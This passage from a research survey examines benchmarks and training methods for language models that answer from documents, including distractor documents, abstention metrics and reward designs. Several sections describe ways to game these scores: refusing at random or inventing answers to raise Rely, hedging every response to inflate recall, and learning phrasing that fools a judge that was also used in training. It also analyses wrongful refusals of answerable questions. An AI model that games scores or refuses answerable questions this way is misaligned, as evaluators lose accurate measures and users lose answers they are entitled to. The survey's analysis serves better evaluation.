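Researchers use "hard negative" for both near-misses and distractors written for the purpose, so two results with that label may not be comparable. Some written distractors come close to contradiction. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses training data in which a language model wrote "partial-chain" passages that share people or relations with the gold documents but lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers discarded any passages that made the question ambiguous.

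When documents contradict each other, a model may be right to abstain or to report both answers, so a drop in accuracy does not show that it was distracted. Testers should report these cases separately.

### Number, position and length

Adding eight distractors to two gold documents lengthens the text, gives the model more documents to compare, and may put the gold documents in the middle. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models used evidence best when it was near the start or end of a long text.

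Length alone can explain much of what looks like distraction. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, about 131,000 tokens of text in which 80 per cent of the distractors were near-misses and the rest were random. They then removed the near-misses in steps. In a second test, they started with 20 per cent near-misses and removed the random passages instead. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both tests until about 47,000 tokens remained, so the gain came mostly from shortening the text. The results diverged only at 27,000 tokens, when near-misses made up 3 per cent of the distractors in the first test and 97 per cent in the second.

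The same researchers also held the length at 128,000 tokens and varied the share of near-misses, using filler sentences for the rest. For Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, 58 per cent of the total loss in accuracy came with the first 10 per cent of near-misses. Their explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens it reads. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that retrieve information, a near-miss token had about 340 times the weight of a filler token. If a context of pure filler has a weight of 1, replacing 10 per cent of it with near-misses raises the weight to

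$$0.1 \times 340 + 0.9 \times 1 = 34.9$$

Replacing the other 90 per cent multiplies the weight by only another factor of about 10. A test comparing 20 per cent near-misses with 80 per cent could therefore wrongly suggest that near-misses hardly matter.

A test that controls for these problems would work as follows:

1. Use the same questions in every condition, with the same gold documents.
2. Fix the number of documents and the total number of tokens. Start with random documents as distractors, then swap some for near-misses of equal length, beginning with a small share.
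3. Keep the gold documents in the same places, or test each question with several placements and average the results.
4. Measure the effect of length separately by adding only random documents.
5. Check that no distractor contains the answer, and compare the results question by question.

Luo and colleagues' benchmark, MUDDLE, comes close to this design. It has 270 questions, each about one long document, so it does not test combining facts across documents. The model receives that document alone, with two or four near-misses, or with two or four random documents. The random documents for one question are near-misses for other questions, so both kinds come from the same pool and are 10 to 40 pages long.

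| Model | Source alone | Four random documents | Four near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |

The effect of near-misses is small and does not appear in all three models. For GPT-5 mini, the gap between near-misses and random documents was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the tests with two and four distractors. But the typical near-miss version had 6 to 11 per cent more text, even though they matched the documents by page count. The source document was in the same position for every model, but its position could differ between the near-miss and random versions of a question.

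### Wrong answers and wrongful refusals

Accuracy can fall because the model takes a wrong answer from a distractor or because it wrongly refuses to answer. Suppose two models each fall from 80 correct answers in 100 to 65. Of the 15 questions lost, the first model answers 13 from distractors and refuses two, while the second answers two from distractors and refuses 13. A heavier penalty for wrong answers might help the first model but would probably make the second refuse even more.

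MUDDLE cannot distinguish these models because its grader marks every refusal as wrong, even though the model is instructed to reply "Not answerable" if the documents lack the answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke report wrongful refusals separately in their results for RSRR.

A tester can take the questions that a model answers correctly from the gold documents alone and add distractors. The tester then sorts the new failures into refusals, answers that appear in a distractor, and other wrong answers. The number of answers that appear in a distractor only estimates how often a distractor misled the model, because a short answer such as "Seattle" may appear in one by coincidence. If the distractors are written for the test, the tester can plant an invented band name as the wrong answer. If the model gives that name, it almost certainly came from the distractor.

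### How far reasoning models fall

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. Three of these datasets (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue) involve answering from documents. The others cover maths, science, logic, social bias, a model's attitudes to itself, and customer-service tasks with software tools. Each question appears in four versions:

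- with no distractors
- with random documents, drawn from a set of 100 sampled for each question
- with random chat history from other people's conversations with chatbots
- with hard negatives, which are the datasets' own near-misses for the document questions and text written by Gemini 2.5 Pro for the rest

A language model checked the written distractors and rejected those that changed the correct answer or gave it away.

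Average scores fell by 8 to 64 per cent with random documents, 16 to 29 per cent with random chats and 30 to 81 per cent with hard negatives. The most extreme figures are due in large part to the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. The model with the 81 per cent fall was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. That figure mainly reflects one customer-service dataset, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its fall is 45 per cent.

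The next table gives ordinary averages for the three document datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.2 | 58.4 | 55.5 | 25.6 |
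| Qwen3 30B | 64.8 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama 8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 18.4 |

Near-misses did the most harm to every model except DeepSeek-R1, which lost more to random documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without distractors but fourth highest with near-misses. All seven models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally lost less, but the two largest lost nearly the same amount.

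Distractors can also make a model answer when it should decline. BBQ, the social-bias dataset, includes questions that give too little information to choose between two people, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. With hard negatives, DeepSeek-R1's score on BBQ fell from 93.0 to 33.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 94.0 to 60.5. Lee and colleagues attribute these falls to random distractors, but their results table lists them under hard negatives. With random documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 90.0.

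Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each question, sorted them by length and compared accuracy across the length groups. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on MuSiQue and one customer-service dataset. With hard negatives, they were less accurate on every dataset compared. Question difficulty cannot explain the pattern, because the responses were sorted within each question. But confusion could cause both the longer responses and the errors, so cutting the reasoning short might not improve accuracy.

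### RARE: a reward for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues also trained three of the models to resist distractors. For each training question, they had a language model write a hint that helps without revealing the answer. They then mixed hints and distractors in the prompts. Under their rationale-aware reward (RARE), the model copies or paraphrases the useful information and puts it between special tags. A judge model gives a reward if this text matches the reference information. The model also earns an outcome reward for a correct answer.

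The experiments used GRPO with three responses per question. RARE can still guide training when all three answers are wrong. If only one response identifies the useful information, it gets an advantage of +1.41 and the other two get −0.71.

Adding RARE to the outcome reward improved the average score over all 11 datasets for every combination of model and distractor type. For Qwen3 4B, the largest reported gain over the untrained model is 55 per cent, with random documents, but this seems to be a misprint. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores is about 44.6, not the printed 55.5, which makes the gain 25 per cent.

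The gains are less consistent on the document datasets. Each cell below gives the ordinary average for the untrained model, the outcome reward alone, and the outcome reward with RARE.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 58.2 / 53.4 / 57.7 | 54.9 / 48.9 / 57.6 | 26.5 / 27.4 / 29.7 |
| Llama 8B | 49.4 / 49.9 / 51.0 | 46.9 / 42.7 / 44.3 | 18.4 / 36.1 / 32.7 |
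| Qwen3 30B | 56.4 / 59.8 / 61.5 | 59.5 / 61.8 / 60.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 / 53.2 |

RARE did better than the outcome reward alone in seven of the nine cells, mostly by one to four points. In two cells, the model trained with RARE scored below the untrained model. The largest improvement, for Llama with near-misses, came from the outcome reward alone.

The untrained Qwen3 30B model scores 48.3 with near-misses here but 30.6 in the main benchmark results, although the paper describes it as the same model in both. That gap is much larger than any difference between the two rewards, so the small gains need independent confirmation.

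Lee and colleagues report that training with RARE also raised scores without distractors, so some of the improvement with distractors may reflect better answering in general. Isolating the gain in robustness would require each trained model's score without distractors, to compare how much distractors lower its score with how much they lower the untrained model's. The grading instructions include a category for questions the model did not attempt, but the published scores do not show how often models refused.

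### Training with fewer distractors first

Another approach is to change how many distractors the model sees during training. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026) test this with Qwen2.5 7B and GRPO in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*. The details and figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *RAG-RL* (2025).

A correct answer earns 5 points, and a small further reward depends on format. The model also lists the documents it used and earns

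$$5 \times \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{number of wrong citations}$$

where recall is the share of gold documents on the list. Unlike ARENA's reward, this one discourages listing every document. With two gold documents and 18 distractors, doing so costs 31 points.

The formula also implies that, for a question with $j$ gold documents, citing a document that is gold with probability $q$ raises the expected reward when $5q/j > 2(1-q)$. This requires $q$ above 44 per cent with two gold documents and above 62 per cent with four. The reward therefore discourages uncertain citations more on longer chains, where the model needs more documents.

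Huang and colleagues compared three training schedules, each with about 5,000 questions per dataset:

- "Max" gives every question its full set of distractors.
- "Linear" starts with at most one distractor and adds more as training goes on.
- "Min-max" gives the first half of the questions at most one distractor and the second half the full set.

The table shows word-overlap scores (F1, out of 100) for the answers. The first figure in each cell is with gold documents only and the second is with distractors.

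| Training | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 / 60.7 | 41.2 / 25.9 | 70.3 / 48.7 |
| Max | 74.3 / 66.0 | 54.6 / 40.9 | 71.8 / 68.0 |
| Linear | 75.7 / 68.7 | 61.1 / 44.7 | 74.3 / 68.9 |
| Min-max | 76.2 / 68.9 | 65.1 / 47.2 | 75.1 / 70.8 |

Min-max scored highest in every column, but on MuSiQue it also had the largest absolute drop when distractors were added, at 17.9 points, compared with 15.3 before training and 13.7 for max. On HotpotQA, the drop under all three schedules stayed within about a point of the untrained model's. Training clearly reduced the drop only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 21.6 points to between 3.8 and 5.4. So on the other two datasets, training improved answers with distractors mainly by improving the model's question answering overall.

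The order of the questions made little difference. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the linear schedule, the MuSiQue score with distractors fell from 44.7 to 44.3. The benefit seems to come from including easy examples. With few distractors, the model is more likely to cite the right documents by chance, and the reward can then reinforce those citations. The citation reward rose much faster in training under min-max than under max.

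The training schedule could matter as much as the reward. On MuSiQue with gold documents only, min-max training with a reward for format alone scored 58.0, compared with 54.6 for max training with the full reward. Adding the answer and citation rewards to min-max training raised its score by 7 points.

Every training question came with all its gold documents, so training gave the model no incentive to abstain. Huang and colleagues suggest adding an "unanswerable" response for cases where the documents don't contain enough information to answer the question.

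### Distractors unlike those in training

It is unclear whether these gains carry over to new kinds of distractor. Huang and colleagues took their training and test distractors from the same datasets, so we can't tell from their results. Lee and colleagues took their random documents and chats from different sources for training and testing, but used the same broad kinds in both.

Their near-miss results partly test whether training on written distractors helps with retrieved ones. A language model wrote the hard negatives used in training, while those in the document tests came from the original datasets. All three models trained with RARE still scored 3 to 14 points higher than the untrained models on these tests. This suggests some transfer, although general improvement could explain part of the gain.

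Two other results differ on how much training with distractors matters. *LongTraceRL* (2026) compares training sets with the same questions and gold passages but different distractors. Confusing documents that a search agent had encountered while working on the question were more effective than random documents or the results of a single search. In the knowledge-editing experiment, however, a version trained without distractor examples still scored 86.2 per cent with four distractors, close to the full version's 87.5. Writing out the reasoning mattered far more in that experiment than practice with distractors.

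A direct test would train a separate model on each kind of distractor and test every model on all the kinds, keeping the questions and total length the same. The kinds should include contradicting documents, because a model trained only on distractors it can safely ignore might also ignore a document that corrects an error in the gold documents.

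## Measuring whether a model refuses when it should

A test of refusal needs both answerable questions, which measure how often a model refuses wrongly, and questions whose documents do not support an answer, which measure how often it refuses when it should. Each response then falls into one of five categories.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | $C$ | $W$ | $R_a$ |
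| Unanswerable question | none | $A_u$ | $R_u$ |

Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong here, even if the model happens to remember the right one. Five common scores use these counts:

- Refusal accuracy, also called abstention recall, is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, $R_u/(R_u + A_u)$.
- Abstention precision is the share of refusals that are justified, $R_u/(R_u + R_a)$.
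- Abstention F1 combines the two as $2R_u/(2R_u + R_a + A_u)$.
- The wrongful-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the model refuses, $R_a/(C + W + R_a)$.
- Balanced accuracy, as Zhao and colleagues calculate it, is the average of refusal accuracy and the share of answerable questions answered correctly.

Many tests have a reference answer for each question but no label for whether the documents support it. Researchers then use only the overall rates of correct answers ($T$), abstentions ($U$) and wrong answers ($F$), which add up to 1. Truthfulness, the score Wei and colleagues use for TruthRL, is $T - F$. Gao and colleagues use the Rely score:

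$$\text{Rely} = (1-U)(1-F) + UT$$

Zhang and colleagues introduced RA-F1, which is meant to give more weight to avoiding errors when the model answers often and more weight to giving correct answers when it abstains often. Let $T$, $F$ and $U$ be the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer. RA-F1 is the harmonic mean of $T$ and the share of attempted answers that are correct, $T/(T+F)$, which simplifies to $2T/(2-U)$.

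### Three models on one test

Suppose three models take a test with 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions. The first model answers all 100 and gets 45 of the answerable ones right. The second refuses all 100. The third answers 39 of the answerable questions correctly, answers 6 incorrectly and refuses 15. It also refuses 30 of the 40 unanswerable ones. The table gives each score as a percentage.

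| Score | Always answers | Always refuses | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal accuracy | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Abstention precision | undefined | 40 | 66.7 |
| Abstention F1 | 0 | 57.1 | 70.6 |
| Wrongful-refusal rate | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Balanced accuracy | 37.5 | 50 | 70 |
| Truthfulness | −10 | 0 | 23 |
| Rely | 45 | 0 | 63.8 |
| RA-F1 | 45 | 0 | 50.3 |
| Coverage (share attempted) | 100 | 0 | 55 |
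| Error among attempts | 55 | undefined | 29.1 |

The selective model does best on all five combined scores. Refusal accuracy and the wrongful-refusal rate each favour one of the extreme models, so neither is very informative on its own.

A model can raise some of these scores by refusing more, without getting any better at choosing what to refuse. If the first model refuses a growing share of questions at random, its F1 climbs from 0 towards 57.1, its balanced accuracy from 37.5 towards 50 and its truthfulness from −10 towards 0. Rely behaves more oddly. If the model refuses a random share $f$ and is right on a share $p$ of the rest, its score is

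$$(1-f)(p+f)$$

With $p = 0.45$, this peaks at 52.6 when the model refuses 27.5 per cent of the questions. Any model that answers everything and makes some mistakes can raise its score by refusing some questions at random, except on RA-F1, which random refusals always lower.

Each score that needs no labels also has a break-even probability. If an answer's probability of being correct is below it, replacing the answer with an abstention improves the score. The break-even probability is 50 per cent for truthfulness. For RA-F1 it is half the current score, so about 25 per cent for the selective model. For Rely it is $1 - 2U$, which depends only on how often the model already abstains, and is 100 per cent for the first model and 10 per cent for the selective one.

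Once a model refuses more than half of the questions, each further refusal lowers Rely, even if the answer it replaces would have been wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are unanswerable. A perfect model answers 40 correctly, refuses 60 and scores 64. If it invented answers to 10 of the unanswerable questions, it would score 65. Rely is therefore a poor choice for a test with many unanswerable questions.

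Changing the mix of questions also changes most of the scores. In the next table, the selective model behaves the same way on each kind of question, and only the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions change.

| Score | 80 answerable, 20 not | 60 answerable, 40 not | 20 answerable, 80 not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention precision | 42.9 | 66.7 | 92.3 |
| Abstention F1 | 54.5 | 70.6 | 82.8 |
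| Truthfulness | 39 | 23 | −9 |
| Rely | 74.8 | 63.8 | 35.8 |
| RA-F1 | 63.0 | 50.3 | 19.3 |

Refusal accuracy, the wrongful-refusal rate and balanced accuracy stay at 75, 25 and 70 throughout. In the last column, a model that always refuses would score 88.9 on F1 and 0 on truthfulness, beating the selective model on both. Results from tests with different mixes are therefore comparable only on the three fixed scores, and only if the questions are similarly hard.

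### Error against coverage

Each of these scores describes a model at one level of caution, while a curve of error rate against coverage shows a range of levels. To draw the curve, the tester ranks the answers by the model's confidence, keeps the most confident share and records the error rate among them, then repeats this for larger shares. The curve is flat if confidence is unrelated to correctness, so refusing at random brings no benefit. If the error rate falls as coverage shrinks, the model's confidence helps separate its better answers from its worse ones.

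The method needs a measure of confidence that varies between answers. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their own confidence. The models gave more than 73 per cent of predictions the highest possible rating, although only 40 to 69 per cent were right. Most answers therefore tie when ranked by these ratings. Measuring how often repeated samples agree may work better.

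Another way to get several points is to train several versions of a model. Zhang and colleagues did this with AWA-RL, which has a setting for how readily the model abstains. Three versions trained with a warm start answered 99, 81 and 62 per cent of questions, and got 44, 34 and 26 per cent of those answers wrong. Each point comes from a separate training run, so some of the differences could be noise.

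### AbstentionBench

The broadest of these tests comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and covers six scenarios:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
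- The question does not make clear what the user wants.

Only the fifth scenario closely matches the problem of missing documents. It includes MuSiQue, QASPER and SQuAD 2.0, but also medical questions without the patient's details and maths problems with everything before the final question removed. An average over the whole benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how well a model answers from several documents.

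Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was close to 100 per cent on most datasets. Focusing on recall is reasonable for the models they tested, but unsafe for a model trained to abstain, which could raise its recall by refusing everything. Model size made little difference to recall. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters averaged 66, 64 and 68 per cent.

Training models to reason made a large difference. The table compares two reasoning models with the models they were built from, in per cent.

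| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1, built from it | 80 | 43 |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points. The average fall was 24 points, or about 35 per cent of the starting level, not 24 per cent as the paper's abstract states. Recall fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training should help most. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

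This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models were trained to imitate larger models' written reasoning. A better test is Tülu 3, a series of Llama models with a version published after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded correct answers lowered average recall by 2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 1 point for the 70-billion-parameter model. The direction matches Shi and colleagues' results with an accuracy-only reward, but the effect is far smaller.

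The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. If so, part of the difficulty is getting models to act on doubts they already have. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall on AbstentionBench, with no significant loss of precision.

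All these figures depend on an automated judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which decides whether each response is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand and used half of them for a final check of the judge, which was right on 88 per cent. It identified 83 per cent of the real abstentions, and 86 per cent of the responses it called abstentions were real. Two larger judges were about as accurate overall but missed more abstentions. Pan and colleagues cite a lower accuracy, 82.3 per cent, for the same Llama 3.1 8B judge.

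These figures imply that the judge also mistakes roughly 9 per cent of ordinary answers for abstentions. If a model really abstains on a share $a$ of unanswerable questions, its measured recall would be about

$$0.83a + 0.09(1-a) = 0.09 + 0.74a$$

Errors of this kind shrink the measured gaps between models. If the judge errs equally often on every model, a measured fall of 24 points would correspond to a real fall of about 32. But the judge's error rate may vary because models express doubt differently, so a measured gap of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of a real difference between models.

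A more serious flaw is that the judge's instructions include the label showing whether the model should have abstained, along with a warning that the label may be wrong. The judge could therefore count a borderline response as an abstention because the label marks abstention as correct, which would raise both recall and precision. Judging the same responses again without the label would show how much it affects these scores.

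### RefusalBench and tests with several documents

Muhamed and colleagues build their test from questions that models can answer. Language models follow one of 176 instructions to rewrite a question or its documents, introducing one of six kinds of problem: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion. Each problem comes in three strengths. The model should refuse at the two higher strengths, but at the lowest the question is still answerable, so refusing is wrong. The test includes only rewritten questions that four models all approve.

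One version has 1,600 questions based on single passages. The other has 1,506 questions with ten passages each, up to five of them relevant. A human expert approved 93.1 per cent of a sample from the first version and 88.3 per cent of a sample from the second, so about one multi-document question in nine may be faulty.

The model must either answer or give a code for the reason it is refusing. Muhamed and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if the code is right, which is stricter than the usual definition of refusal accuracy. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with one passage, 73.0 per cent, but fell to 36.1 per cent with ten passages. The best result with ten was DeepSeek-R1's 47.4 per cent.

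These figures combine a model's ability to notice a problem with its ability to name it. On the single-passage version, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3 per cent of the questions it should have refused, but it picked the right reason for only 54.1 per cent of its refusals. It also refused more than 60 per cent of the answerable questions. Such a model would score well on ordinary refusal accuracy but still be of little use.

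Models often chose "missing information" when the real problem was something else. Missing information was among the easier problems for every model to identify, while the wrong level of detail was nearly impossible. The headline figure of less than 50 per cent therefore probably understates how well models notice a missing document. Besides having trouble naming the reason, models failed to refuse much more often with ten passages than with one.

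Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither size nor longer reasoning helps. Their result for reasoning is clear but narrow. Up to 4,096 tokens of extra thinking improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by less than a point. Their claim about size does not fit their data. On single passages, Llama 3.1's score tripled between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo-2's rose from 5.1 to 19.3 per cent between 1 and 32 billion. Only Qwen 1.5's score stayed low at every size.

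These models date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested models on HotpotQA with three retrieved passages. DeepSeek-chat, the largest model they tested, answered 68.9 per cent of answerable questions correctly and refused 76.0 per cent of unanswerable ones, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5. The small Qwen model trained with GRACE reached 78.9.

The prompt affected refusal accuracy even more than the model did. When Zhao and colleagues used SuRe, a prompting method that assumes the passages contain an answer, DeepSeek-chat's refusal accuracy fell from 76.0 to 1.0 per cent. A refusal score therefore measures the combination of model and prompt.

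### Faults in scoring

A grader that accepts only a fixed refusal string can miss refusals that are worded differently. Zhao and colleagues scored the same responses both by exact match and with a language model as judge. The table shows refusal accuracy on HotpotQA, in per cent. TrustAlign is a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Model | Exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|
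| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 16.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, TrustAlign | 0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRACE | 66.2 | 66.2 |

GRACE improved refusals by 50 points under exact match, but by only about 5 points in the judge's scores. TrustAlign eliminated refusals under exact match, while the judge's scores showed the model refusing nearly everything. Most of GRACE's apparent gain under exact match came from learning the expected wording. The same risk applies to any comparison between an untrained model and one trained to write a set phrase such as NO-RES.

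Hedged answers are harder to classify. A strict grader could count "It may have been Malfunkshun, but the documents do not confirm this" as an answer, while AbstentionBench's judge would probably count it as an abstention, because its instructions accept clear expressions of doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues' human annotators had a separate label for partial abstentions, but the judge's label is only yes or no. A model could therefore raise its recall to nearly 100 per cent by adding a warning to every response, and only its precision and wrongful-refusal rate would show the problem.

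A disclaimer followed by a definite answer raises the same difficulty. When GRACE's model answers from memory with a warning, Zhao and colleagues count the response as a refusal whether or not the answer is right. If software extracts only the final answer, the user receives an unsupported answer without the warning. Reporting these responses separately would let readers count them as either refusals or answers.

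TIAR's results share a weakness with CRAFT's, because the same judge scored both training and testing. Pan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and it was also one of the two models they trained. If the judge misclassifies "sources generally suggest Malfunkshun" as an abstention, training could teach the model to use that phrase when it is unsure, and the judge would then score this as better abstention in testing. A different judge in testing might make different mistakes and expose the problem.

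Models may also grade their own writing differently from that of others. When Muhamed and colleagues had models check rewritten test questions, the models approved on average 91.0 per cent of their own questions and 82.1 per cent of other models'. But Claude Sonnet 4 approved only 75.7 per cent of its own and 97.3 per cent of other models'. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the single-passage test on which it had the best refusal score. Grading itself probably affected its refusal score less than its answer score, because a refusal only has to match a code.

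### What a study should report

At a minimum, a study of refusal should give:

- The number of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals on answerable questions, and the number of refusals and answers on unanswerable ones. Readers can calculate every score in the worked example from these five counts.
- How many answers to unanswerable questions matched a reference answer, since some researchers count these as correct.
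- How many refusals also contained an answer, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.
- The same counts for the model before training, with the same prompt and grader.
- How often the judge disagreed with human labels, separately for the model before and after training. The judge should not be the one used in training.
- Error rates at several levels of coverage, if the study claims that one method makes better choices about when to answer.
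- The number of training runs and the margin of error. With only 40 unanswerable questions, a refusal accuracy of 75 per cent is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

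## What fewer wrong answers cost

A model that gives fewer wrong answers after training may have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may only refuse more often. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 56 right and 24 wrong. After training, it answers 60 and gets 48 right and 12 wrong, so it makes 12 fewer errors but also gives eight fewer correct answers.

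A tester can check whether training improved the model's judgement by keeping only the original model's 60 most confident answers. If 48 of them are right, training changed only how cautious the model is, and a confidence cut-off would have had the same effect. If only 42 are right, which is the average from dropping 20 answers at random, the original model's confidence was no guide to which answers were right, and training did improve its judgement.

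This compares the models at equal coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of the questions. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares models by "coverage at risk", the largest share of questions a model can answer while the error rate among its answers stays within a chosen limit. RSRR wrongly refused more questions than the untrained model, and TruthRL gave up correct answers that an accuracy-only reward would have kept, but without either comparison, these results don't show whether the models chose their refusals well.

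### AWA-RL at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of their search agent that allow a comparison between AWA-RL and a fixed abstention reward. The table gives results for warm-started models, as percentages averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. This report's author calculated the columns for wrong answers and for correct minus wrong, and the comparisons below the table.

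| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Correct minus wrong | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention reward | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 11.6 | 55.6 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.125 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 58.2 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 58.5 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.25 | 50.9 | 22.5 | 26.6 | 24.3 | 57.3 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 48.4 | 30.6 | 21.0 | 27.4 | 56.8 |
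| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | 29.9 | 56.1 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 21.5 | 55.3 |
| Fixed reward of 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 | 27.6 | 56.1 |
| Fixed reward of 0.6 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 55.0 |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 | 29.3 | 54.0 |

RA-F1 is highest at $\gamma = 0.2$, while correct minus wrong is highest at $\gamma = 1$. The model trained with 0.2 answers 19.1 more questions in every 100 than the model trained with 1, and 7.1 of those extra answers (37 per cent) are right. Extra answers raise correct minus wrong only if more than 50 per cent of them are right, but the threshold for RA-F1 is about 29 per cent here, so these answers lower correct minus wrong and raise RA-F1. For a user, $\gamma = 0.2$ is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 60 per cent of the benefit from a correct one.

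Neither winner shows whether AWA-RL beats a fixed reward when both refuse equally often. The closest pair in the table is AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.25$ and a fixed reward of 0.2, which refuse 22.5 and 23.9 per cent of questions. AWA-RL answers about two percentage points more of the questions correctly. The gain is largest on MuSiQue, at 3.9 points, against 1.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.2 on HotpotQA. Interpolating between neighbouring runs suggests that the advantage shrinks to about half a point when the models refuse 34 to 38 per cent of questions.

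Zhang and colleagues report only one result per setting, so even the two points could be noise. They also didn't test any fixed reward between 0 and 0.2 with a warm start, so their preferred setting has no close comparison. AWA-RL clearly helped without a warm start, because it prevented the collapse that even a tiny fixed reward caused, but most of its advantage disappears with a warm start.

Both kinds of training produced selective refusals. If the model with no abstention reward refused 38.3 per cent of questions at random, it would get about 34.5 per cent right, while the $\gamma = 1$ model gets 45.8 per cent right. But the experiment doesn't include the most useful comparison, which is the model with no abstention reward refusing whenever its own confidence falls below a cut-off.

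### Chow's rule

Such cut-offs are much older than language models. In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to classify a case. In the general form that *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives, the system should reject a case when the expected loss from its prediction is at least $c$, the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing, the expected loss is $1 - p$, so the system should answer only when

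$$p > 1 - c$$

This is the break-even rule again, with $p^* = 1 - c$. At a rejection cost of 0.2, the system answers when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost to show that the system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below 0.8, not estimate its exact value.

According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Chow also proved that the error rate and the rejection rate each move in only one direction as the cost of rejecting changes. As the confidence threshold for answering rises, each additional refusal is less likely to remove a wrong answer. Ten more refusals remove about nine wrong answers and one correct one when the threshold passes 10 per cent, but about one wrong answer and nine correct ones when it passes 90 per cent. *Cost of postselection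 in decision theory* (2015) describes these diminishing returns in Chow's error and rejection curve. So even a model that knows exactly how likely each of its answers is to be correct has to give up more and more correct answers for each further error it avoids.

Real systems have to estimate $p$. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates contained large errors. Language models' estimates often contain large errors, which is one reason to train the models to abstain.

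### Training the model or filtering its answers

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using short factual questions without documents. For a requested threshold $\tau$, a correct answer earned $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeded $\tau$.

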